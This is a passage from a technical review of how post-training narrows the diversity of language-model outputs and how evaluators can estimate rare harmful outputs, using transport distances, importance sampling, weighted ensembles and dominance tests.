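The Vendi score uses the same embeddings. It puts the cosine similarities of all pairs in a K × K table, divides the table by K and computes its eigenvalues λ. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), which runs from 1 for identical answers to K for answers that are all at right angles to one another. These are the two measures for some simple sets of 16 answers:

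| Answers | Average distance D | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| 15 identical, one at right angles to them | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Two groups of eight, at right angles | 0.53 | 2 |
| All different, every pair 0.32 apart | 0.32 | 4.2 |

Researchers often read the Vendi score as an effective number of modes. This can mislead because, as the last row shows, answers can score 4.2 without falling into four kinds, or into any groups at all. In the second row, one unusual answer in 16 barely changes either measure.

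For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so D is the total variance of the answers and its square root behaves like a standard deviation. If a model keeps 34% of its base model's D, its dispersion ratio is the square root of 0.34, or about 0.58. The spread falls by about 42%, while D falls by 66%.

Neither measure uses a reference. Suppose half of a base model's answers recommend A and half recommend B. After training, half recommend C and half D, which are just as far apart. Both scores stay the same, although every answer has changed. D does give a lower limit on the transport distance, because two sets of answers can't differ in spread by more than W2:

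$$W_2(\mu,\nu)\ge\left|\sqrt{D_\mu}-\sqrt{D_\nu}\right|.$$

If D falls from 0.32 to 0.11, W2 is at least 0.23, and it could be much larger if the content of the answers has also changed. D doesn't measure how varied the answers should be, so a high value for the base model may reflect useful alternatives or nonsense.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Olmo 3's developers trained three lines of models from one base model. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, then went through DPO and RL. The Instruct line had the same three stages, with data from more sources. The six RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages, so RL started directly from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues report the change in D as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks:

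| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Share of D kept | Approximate dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% | 0.62 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% | 0.58 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% | 0.96 |

The average D fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The base model's stories were its most varied outputs, with a Vendi score of 6.9, which fell to 2.6 in both final models. A language model judge still preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

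Counting distinct phrases would not have revealed this loss. For stories in the Think line, the length-adjusted count rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while D fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the final model's stories were more alike even though their wording was more varied.

The two SFT figures are not independent, because Instruct-SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That model had 38% of the base model's D, and training on the Instruct data raised it to 62%. This recovery supports the researchers' view that the breadth of the data matters. It is not conclusive, because the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added function calls, and no run trained the base model directly on the Instruct data. The Think line's lower D before DPO also helps explain why DPO removed only 4 points there, compared with 23 in the Instruct line.

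RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive because this training changed most of the models very little. On GSM8K, the school math problems, they answered between 50% and 61% correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model. Their stories were about as good as the base model's. The clearest exception is a version trained for longer on code. Its first-try success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its D on that task rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. Among its correct programs, however, D was only 0.071, so the variety came mainly from programs that failed.

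Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and they conclude that this never restores diversity. That holds for most tasks, but in their results summarization appears to be an exception. On Reddit posts, D doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it roughly doubled on the two sets of news articles. The summaries also got much worse. On the Reddit posts, the judge preferred 12.5% of them to a reference summary, down from 38%, so much of the recovered diversity may come from bad summaries.

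Sampling settings explain little of the loss of diversity. At its recommended settings, the base model would have had a D of 0.37 instead of 0.32, making the loss slightly larger. Length is harder to rule out as a cause. Karouzos and colleagues found no clear link between average length and diversity across tasks, but that comparison can't show whether the post-trained models' answers are more alike because they are longer than the base model's.

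### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

A base model that gives ten different wrong answers to a math problem is varied in a way nobody wants. To separate this from a real loss, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and computed D twice, first over all 16 answers and then over the correct ones alone. If training only removes errors, D among correct answers should stay about the same. The last column of this table divides the fall in D among correct answers by the fall among all answers:

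| Task | All answers, base | All answers, final Instruct | Correct only, base | Correct only, final Instruct | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
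| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

The shares given in the paper are 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for math, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. Most are close to those in the table, but the MBPP share in the table is 62%. Since the two MBPP figures add up to 100%, the paper may have given the share due to removed errors for that task.

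The HumanEval result is weak evidence that narrowing is rare in code. Computing D among correct answers requires at least two correct answers to a problem, and the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 tries. Its figure of 0.123 comes from at most 23 problems, probably easy ones, while the Instruct figure covers nearly all 164. It would be fairer to compare the models only on problems that both solved at least twice.

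Narrowing reduces the benefit of drawing many answers and choosing among them. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but it raised the final Think model's by only 0.4 percentage points, to 93.4%. Despite the lost variety, Think is still far better than the base model at these problems. On HumanEval, Think averages 87.7% accuracy on a single try and Instruct 81.2%, but with 16 tries Instruct solves 98.2% of the problems and Think 95.7%. A programmer who can run all 16 programs would therefore do better with Instruct.

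### Longer answers that combine several views

For open-ended questions, no answer key can tell errors from useful alternatives. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that the apparent loss is mostly harmless there. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, sampling five answers per question. Their measure of similarity was the number of word stems that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. These are the averages for 434 questions on controversial topics:

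| Model | Similarity between answers | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.17 | 37 |
| Llama 2 base, with example answers in the prompt | 0.23 | 203 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.36 | 412 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 |

Most base answers took one side, while most chat answers presented both. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from variety across answers to variety within each answer, and call the latter Overton pluralism. They had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how much of it a chat answer covered. The base answers with the most uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, so Lake and colleagues conclude that the chat model had lost little useful information.

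Length can raise this similarity measure, because longer texts on one topic share more words. But length doesn't fully explain the results, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were the most alike although they were much shorter than Llama 2 chat's. Using GPT-4 as the judge is a more serious problem. GPT-4 is itself a chat model and might rate an unusual view as unhelpful because chat models rarely express it.

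Karouzos and colleagues conclude that each side of the dispute is partly right, to a degree that depends on the task. Their evidence comes only from tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't settle the dispute for controversial questions, where it may matter most. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values, the Think line lost 78% of its D.

A large transport distance between whole answers does not necessarily mean that post-training removed a view. If a base model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a chat model always explains both sides, the distance is large and the chat model's answers have no variety, but both views are still present. An evaluator could instead split every answer into separate claims and compare the two sets of claims. The distance would then be close to zero if both models gave the same arguments equally often. Comparing claims would be the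 wrong measure for simulating a population, though, because most people hold only one of the views. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether users need variety within each answer or across answers.

### What KL-regularized training favors

Another dispute concerns whether the usual training objective causes the loss. In RL from human preferences, training typically maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is normally the model after SFT. With r for the reward, the best possible output distribution satisfies

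$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

for any two answers A and B. DPO aims at the same distribution without a separate reward model.

If two answers earn the same reward, the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model, so a good answer that was rare there stays rare. If the rewards differ even slightly, the exponential can greatly magnify the difference. One transport-penalty experiment described below uses a β of 0.005 for its KL baseline on summaries. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

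GX-Chen and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that KL-regularized RL is designed to collapse. According to the summary of their argument in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), with common rewards and penalty strengths the best distribution is concentrated, whichever direction of the KL divergence the penalty uses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected reward itself and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it. Always giving one perfect answer yields the same expected reward as alternating between two, so maximizing expected reward does not favor keeping the second. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes get larger rewards and the outcomes' probabilities end up proportional to their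 original rewards.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that KL and entropy penalties prevent collapse. It proves that the best distribution gives some probability to everything the reference model can produce. This result is correct but offers little protection in practice, because an answer with a probability of 1 in 22,000 would almost never appear among 16 samples.

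The Olmo 3 results suggest that this theory explains only part of the loss. In both lines, the largest loss relative to the base model was already present after SFT, which has neither a reward nor a KL penalty. The RL stages had no KL penalty and changed D by only 4 or 5 points. DPO, whose objective includes the penalty, lowered D by 23 points in the Instruct line, so it fits the theory best.

### Fine-tuning on enough human answers

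Skobelev and colleagues tested whether SFT inevitably reduces diversity. They measured the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's value by the human value. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, the human collision probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time has a collision probability of 0.82. The ratio is then 1.41, and because it is above 1, the model's answers vary too little compared with people's. A ratio below 1 would mean they vary too much.

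Four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters were fine-tuned on answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could increase the ratio. The model that started closest to 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

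Exact matches are too rare to count in code, so Skobelev and colleagues measured the average structural similarity between two programs instead. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios were between 0.74 and 1.64, with two models more varied than human programmers and two less. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four medians toward 1.

These results show that SFT can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. This fits the Olmo 3 results, in which the largest loss of variety occurred with the SFT data drawn from the fewest sources. The experiments did not include preference optimization or RL. In Ziaei's survey training, by contrast, SFT reduced the spread of answers. Ziaei tested the model on different questions from those used in training and always took its most probable answer, and either difference from these experiments could explain the reduced spread.

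A ratio of 1 does not mean that the model gives the right answers. If people split 70 to 30 between A and B and a model splits 30 to 70, the ratio is 1, but 40% of the probability is in the wrong place. The paper proves that if people's answers have distribution p and the model's have q, their collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of D_KL(p‖q). A model that matches the human distribution closely must therefore also have the right amount of variety. For short survey answers the bound is informative, since a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of at most 0.1. For whole texts, the divergences at each token add up. An average of 0.002 per token reaches 1 after 500 tokens, and the bound then rules nothing out, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

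### A transport penalty during training

Optimal transport can also be used during training. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a smoothed transport distance between the trained model's and the reference model's next-token probabilities at each position in an answer. Unlike KL, this distance accounts for how similar tokens are. Its ground cost is the distance between the tokens' embeddings, so moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" adds less to the penalty than moving it from "cat" to "table".

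Computing this exactly for a whole vocabulary would be too slow, so the method keeps the 128 most probable tokens from each model, combines the rest into one dummy token, and runs the Sinkhorn algorithm. During training, it subtracts the resulting penalty for each token from the reward. Training took only 2.5% longer than with KL.

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on summaries and on dialogue. GPT-4 preferred the new method's output to the KL version's in 61% of comparisons on summaries and 62% on dialogue. With the larger Gemma-7B, the figure for summaries was 53%. The dialogue data cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, but GPT-4 compared the answers only on helpfulness.

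They did not measure the diversity of whole answers. Their closest result is that the ten most probable next tokens lay closer together in embedding space than with KL. They interpret this as greater coherence, but it also means the likely next tokens differed less in meaning.

A distance between next tokens can also miss large differences between whole answers. Suppose the reference model starts half its answers with "Yes" and half with "No", then defends that position for 200 words. The trained model always starts with "Yes" and continues as the reference would. Without smoothing, the penalty is half the distance between the tokens "Yes" and "No", and it applies only at the first token, however different the two arguments are. Na and colleagues' own check suggests that the penalty is only weakly related to the meaning of whole answers. The correlation between a low penalty and similar meaning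 in the two models' answers was 0.22 for summaries and 0.17 for dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for KL.

The choice of reference also limits the method, which keeps the trained model close to the SFT model rather than the base model. Staying close to the SFT model can't restore the variety that SFT has already removed, which was more than half in the Think line.

### How to test safety fine-tuning

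No published study appears to measure how far safety fine-tuning alone moves a model from its base in transport distance. Karouzos and colleagues measured whole training stages, whose data serve many purposes. A sound test would train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on the full data and the other on data in which harmless examples replace the safety examples, so that both get the same amount of training. The evaluator would then measure each copy's distance from the base model and subtract the second copy's distance from the first's. Repeating both training runs several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its developers published both the training data and the checkpoints.

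An evaluation should report distances from the base model separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Post-training should make a model converge on refusal when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, but it should preserve variety when someone asks for birthday party ideas. Suppose one model moves 0.9 from the base on harmful prompts and 0.1 on harmless ones, while another moves 0.5 on both. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both average 0.5, although the first model has changed mostly where it should. The harmless set should include prompts that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because needless refusals are most likely on those.

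Refusals on harmless prompts should also be counted separately. If a model refuses 10% of the time and otherwise answers exactly like the copy without safety training, W1 is 10% of the average distance between a refusal and that copy's answers. W1 could have the same value if the model's answers had instead become less varied overall. To distinguish these cases, evaluators can report the refusal rate and recompute W1 without the refusals.

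The base model shows where a model started, not where it should end up, so the test also needs a set of acceptable answers. For harmless prompts, these could be answers by many people, or base-model answers that passed a quality check. For harmful prompts, they would include refusals in different words and safe, partial help. The evaluator can then read the distances together with D:

| Distance from base | Distance from acceptable answers, compared with the copy without safety training | D of the model's answers | Likely explanation |
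|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Smaller | Lower | Training removed bad answers |
| Large | Larger | Lower | Training removed good answers too |
| Large | Larger | About the same | The content has shifted |

Prompt format, sampling settings and length should be the same for all models. Base models need a few example answers before they respond like an assistant, and those examples change the outputs. In Lake and colleagues' results, adding examples raised the base model's average length from 37 to 203 words without any training. Every model should therefore get the same examples and a target length, such as 100 words. Cutting answers off at 100 words would be worse, because it could remove the second half of an answer that presents two sides.

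Finally, the distances need a floor, which is the distance between two independent sets of base-model answers with as many answers per prompt as in the main comparison. Without it, a collapsed model could again look closer to the base than a second base sample does. Energy distance corrects for this by doubling the average distance between the two sets and subtracting the average distance within each set. At the base model's average D of 0.32, the energy distance is about 0 for two base samples and 0.33 for a model that always gives the central answer.

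Even with these controls, 16 answers per prompt are too few to find most of the harmful outputs that remain after safety fine-tuning. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among them.

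## Rare harmful outputs

Safety training makes many harmful answers rare but not impossible. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it gives one harmful answer a day on average. A sample of a few answers per prompt will almost never include one, so several research groups have developed ways to search for them directly.

### Ten thousand answers to the same question

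Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five safety-tuned models. The questions came from a public test set called StrongREJECT and contained no tricks for getting around the models' training. For each question, the researchers took one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A judge model scored every answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of questions with at least one harmful answer:

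| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If each answer to a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 answers is harmful. The right-hand column therefore does not mean that the models often comply.

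Such counts are also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions, even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's low figure is somewhat reassuring, because even if every answer flagged for Olmo were a mistake, and mistakes were equally likely on all questions, the judge's error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. Its error rate on the other models' answers could be higher.

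The ranking of models can change with the number of samples per question. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per question, and to more after that. This can happen when one model's harmful answers are concentrated on a few questions and another's are spread across many. For example, model A might give a harmful answer half the time on 2% of questions and never on the rest, while model B gives one once in 2,000 tries on every question. With one answer per question, A fails on 1% of questions and B on 0.05%. With 10,000 answers per question, A fails on 2% and B on more than 99%. Model A produces 20 times as many harmful answers on average, but a user who keeps trying could get one from B on almost any question.

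### Importance sampling

Ten thousand answers per question are expensive, and nearly all of them are refusals. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a second model, the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the difference. With p(x) for the probability that the tested model gives answer x, q(x) for the proposal's probability, and h(x) equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise,

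$$\Pr(\text{harm})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[h(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

The evaluator samples from the proposal and averages the expression in the last bracket. The result is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer the tested model can.

If one harmful answer has probability 0.0001 under the tested model and 0.1 under the proposal, it appears about 50 times in 500 draws from the proposal. Each appearance has weight 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of about 13%. Direct sampling would need about 550,000 answers to be as accurate.

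Real savings are much smaller, because harmful answers take many forms and the ratio p/q varies among them. A few answers with large ratios can dominate the average. If the proposal rarely produces the harmful answers that are most likely under the tested model, most estimates will be too low. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

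The researchers' check is weak at the lowest probabilities. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the direct sample of 10,000 answers contains only one harmful answer on average. They also left out questions for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. A question with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it stays, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high.

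Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs without using a second model. They generate many answers in parallel and pause at set points to group the unfinished ones by how likely each seems to become harmful. They then copy answers in sparse groups and drop some in crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average however they form the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it noisy.

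They compared this method with Angell and colleagues' on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 answers per run and averaging five runs. The last column of the table is the standard error that plain sampling would have with the same number of answers:

| Type of request | Harm rate | Error, importance sampling | Error, weighted ensemble | Standard error, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
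| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

The new method had the smaller error in every row, but plain sampling would probably have done about as well or better, because these outputs are not rare enough to need a special method. A more relevant test used a tiny story-writing model and toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. In that test, the best version of the weighted ensemble needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling.

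Importance sampling can also become inaccurate when the definition of harm changes after sampling. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling so that milder stories also counted. Importance sampling's error rose from 3% to 58% because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The weighted ensemble's error stayed between 1% and 14%, depending on the version.

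Both methods need access to a model's internals, which the strongest commercial models do not provide.

### Rare behavior across prompts

A model's risk also depends on how people phrase their questions. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one question, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm rate rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. Directly sampling 10,000 answers could easily confirm the 28% rate, but not the rate of 1 in 8 million.

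The researchers also used the estimates to forecast risk on new questions. If a share s of questions have a harm rate above some limit, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds that limit is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at 1% and n at 100, that is 63%. The forecasts were accurate when the researchers estimated s from 30% of the rewordings and tested the forecasts on the other 70%. But the random split probably put rewordings of the same question on both sides, so the test was easier than forecasting for new questions.

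Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define the tail entirely over prompts. It is the probability that a randomly drawn prompt leads to a response at or above a severity threshold τ:

$$p(\tau)=\Pr_{\text{prompt}}\left[\,\text{severity}(\text{response})\ge\tau\,\right].$$

For open models they use greedy decoding, so each prompt has exactly one response. The prompts are random strings of 40 tokens, generated with the help of a small language model. The behaviors are running on for at least 20,000 tokens and repeating the same text, which are costly but not harmful in content. For length, the method works as follows:

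1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets a threshold that about 10% of random prompts reach.
3. Vary the kept prompts at random, rejecting any variation whose response falls below the threshold, until there are 1,000 again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the current prompts reach the target length, then multiply the shares from all the rounds.

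In one run, Qwen3-14B's thresholds were 440 and 645 tokens. After the second threshold, 33% of the prompts led to responses of 20,000 tokens or more. This gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or 0.33%, using 2,800 responses. Plain sampling would have found about nine such responses among 2,800, so the advantage is modest at this rate, but it grows for rarer behavior. In all four comparisons, the average of five runs fell within plain sampling's 95% interval.

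The probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models given prompts from the same source. It was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning settings. These two rates are not directly comparable, because a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude. Changing the source of the prompts lowered one Nemotron model's rate from 55% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

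*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related method from statistical physics to a model's internal activations. To estimate harm in actual use, an evaluator would have to combine both kinds of tail by averaging each prompt's harm rate over the prompts people send.

### What a transport distance would have shown

When each answer is scored only as harmful or not, W1 is the difference between the two harm rates. If a model's harm rate is 1 in 10,000, two samples of 10,000 of its answers have an average W1 of about 0.0001, as large as the rate itself. An evaluator would need about 235,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. W2 would not help, because here it is the square root of W1, so a permutation test gives the same p-value for both.

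Targeted sampling is therefore needed for detection, but it can also supply data for computing a distance. The weights p(x)/q(x) let an evaluator estimate the share of answers above any harm score, not only above one threshold. From two curves of this share against the score, the evaluator could compute the tail's contribution to W1, or the expected shortfall. The proposal distribution would have to produce answers at every score in the tail, which importance sampling failed to do after the change of definition. The weighted ensemble suits this use better because its weighted answers represent the model's whole output distribution.

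Transport distances may be more useful for comparing harm rates across questions. On a logarithmic scale, W1 is the average number of factors of ten by which the rates differ. If every question's rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average harm rate rises by 0.000009, but W1 is 1. Rates too small for the samples to support should count as equal, or the distance will mostly reflect estimates that nobody can check. When both models answer the same questions, the change in each question's rate is more informative than W1, which ignores which question has which rate.

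A graded severity score helps if it records near misses. Suppose 5% of a model's answers rise from 0 to 0.5 on the StrongREJECT judge's scale. The harm rate stays the same because its threshold is 0.75, but W1 is 0.025. A sample of 500 would contain about 25 of the changed answers. The average score also rises by 0.025, so the benefit comes from the graded score, not the transport distance.

W2 is more useful for scores with a wide range, such as response length. If one response in 1,000 runs to 20,000 tokens instead of 400, W1 is about 20 tokens and W2 about 620. This gap shows that the change is concentrated in a few responses. For scores without an upper limit, a higher p also gives a stronger guarantee. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) considers a reference whose probability of exceeding x falls like a power of x. If only Wp is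 known to be small, the same probability for the model's outputs may fall as slowly as x^(−p). In that worst case, doubling x halves the probability under a W1 limit and quarters it under a W2 limit.

A tail-restricted distance compares only the worst fraction a of each distribution:

$$\frac1a\int_{1-a}^{1}\left|F_\mu^{-1}(u)-F_\nu^{-1}(u)\right|du.$$

Restricting the distance to the worst answers helps when ordinary variation among mild answers hides a severe failure. Suppose harm scores are normally spread evenly from 0 to 3, and a new version gives an answer scoring 10 once in 1,000 tries. W1 between the old and new versions is then 0.0085. Two samples of 5,000 answers from the old version alone would typically differ by about 0.019, so the failure would probably go unnoticed. For the worst 1% of answers, the distance between versions is 0.70, compared with less than 0.01 between two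 samples from the old version. Counting answers that score above 9 would work just as well, but only if the evaluator had chosen that threshold in advance.

### One-sided comparisons

For safety, it matters whether scores moved up or down, but W1 counts both. A one-sided transport cost charges for raising a harm score and lets the score fall for free:

$$V=\int_0^1\max\bigl(F_{\text{new}}^{-1}(u)-F_{\text{old}}^{-1}(u),\,0\bigr)\,du.$$

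V is zero exactly when the new version's harm score is no higher than the old one's at any quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. When V is positive, it measures how badly the new version violates this condition. V is as easy to compute as W1 because sorting still gives an optimal coupling for one-sided costs of this kind, a fact that Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) use in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*.

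In the earlier example, the old version's harm scores were 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the new version's were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9. Only the highest score gets worse, rising by 5, but the lower scores fall by a total of 5. The improvement and the worsening therefore both average 1 across the five scores, so first-order dominance favors neither version.

Second-order dominance can often settle such cases. It compares the expected shortfall at every fraction:

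| Worst answers included | Old version, average harm | New version, average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 of 5 | 3.50 | 6.00 |
| 3 of 5 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| 4 of 5 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| All 5 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The old version is never worse, so it dominates at second order. A risk-averse person, for whom each extra point of harm matters at least as much as the one before, would prefer the old version or be indifferent. With only five answers from each version, this result could be due to chance.

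### Dominance tests in ranking and training

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used both kinds of dominance to rank models. Exact dominance is rare in samples, so they used a violation ratio, which divides the squared one-sided cost by squared W2. In the harm example, the ratio is 25/34, or 0.74, for the claim that the new version is safer and 0.26 for the opposite claim, so the old version comes closer to dominating. For second-order dominance, they built a similar ratio from running totals of the quantiles, starting with the worst.

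One study compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight quality measures into one score. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats the others, but close to last by the dominance tests. A win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, so this result does not show that an ordinary average would also have ranked Flan-T5 too high. In a toxicity test with about 200,000 completions per model, first- and second-order dominance gave the same ranking of five models.

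Combining measures into one score hides how they vary together. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) compares models on nine measures at once. One model dominates another if some coupling pairs their results so that the first is at least as good on every measure. The violation of dominance is again a one-sided transport cost, summed over the measures and smoothed with the Sinkhorn algorithm to reduce sampling error. On the same kind of instruction data, the resulting ranking agreed better with ChatGPT's preferences than rankings based on combined scores did. Neither study looked for outputs as rare as those in the repeated-sampling experiments.

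Other researchers have used dominance in training. Melnyk and colleagues trained models so that preferred answers dominate rejected ones in reward. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to harm. The earlier Safe RLHF method limits a model's average harm score, whereas the 2026 method requires a minimum one-sided improvement over a reference model and can put more weight on the worst quantiles. When all the weight is on the worst fraction *a*, the improvement minus the worsening equals the reduction in expected shortfall.

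The requirement sets a minimum for the improvement but no limit on the worsening. In the harm example, the new version would pass an unweighted requirement of 1, even though the harm of its worst answer rose from 4 to 9. The guarantee of lower risk holds only if the worsening is small enough, and Chittepu and colleagues say that the worsening usually shrinks during training.

The experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters. The version weighted toward the tail had a lower expected shortfall than Safe RLHF but a higher average harm score. The harm model that guided training classified its answers as safe on 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. On new prompts, a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the tail-weighted model in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, but this gap was smaller than the variation between training runs.

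### Severity-weighted losses

A simpler approach is to assign a cost to each kind of outcome. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, run the same task many times, sort the responses into outcomes and compute the expected loss:

$$L=\sum_i p_i\,C_i,$$

where pᵢ is the observed share of outcome i and Cᵢ is its cost. They also report the total share of undesirable outcomes, which can reveal whether a safeguard reduced it.

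The expected loss is still an average, so its estimate depends on whether the sample contains the high-loss outcomes. If a disaster has probability 1 in 1,000 and loss 1,000, and a routine error has probability 10% and loss 1, the true expected loss is 1.1. In 100 runs, the disaster has a 90% chance of not appearing, in which case the estimate is about 0.1. If it appears once, the estimate jumps to about 10. Estimating the disaster's probability with importance sampling would make the result much more stable.

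Garcia-Lorite and Merino used only 50 to 100 runs and acknowledge that they may have missed tail events. In one task, a Gemini model classified a borrower whose correct risk category was "medium". Some responses began with "high risk" and then changed to "medium", so the measured error rate depended on whether the researchers counted the first category or the final one. A small number of runs can also make a safeguard look better than it is. If undesirable outcomes fall from 3 in 100 runs to none, the observed reduction is 100%, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
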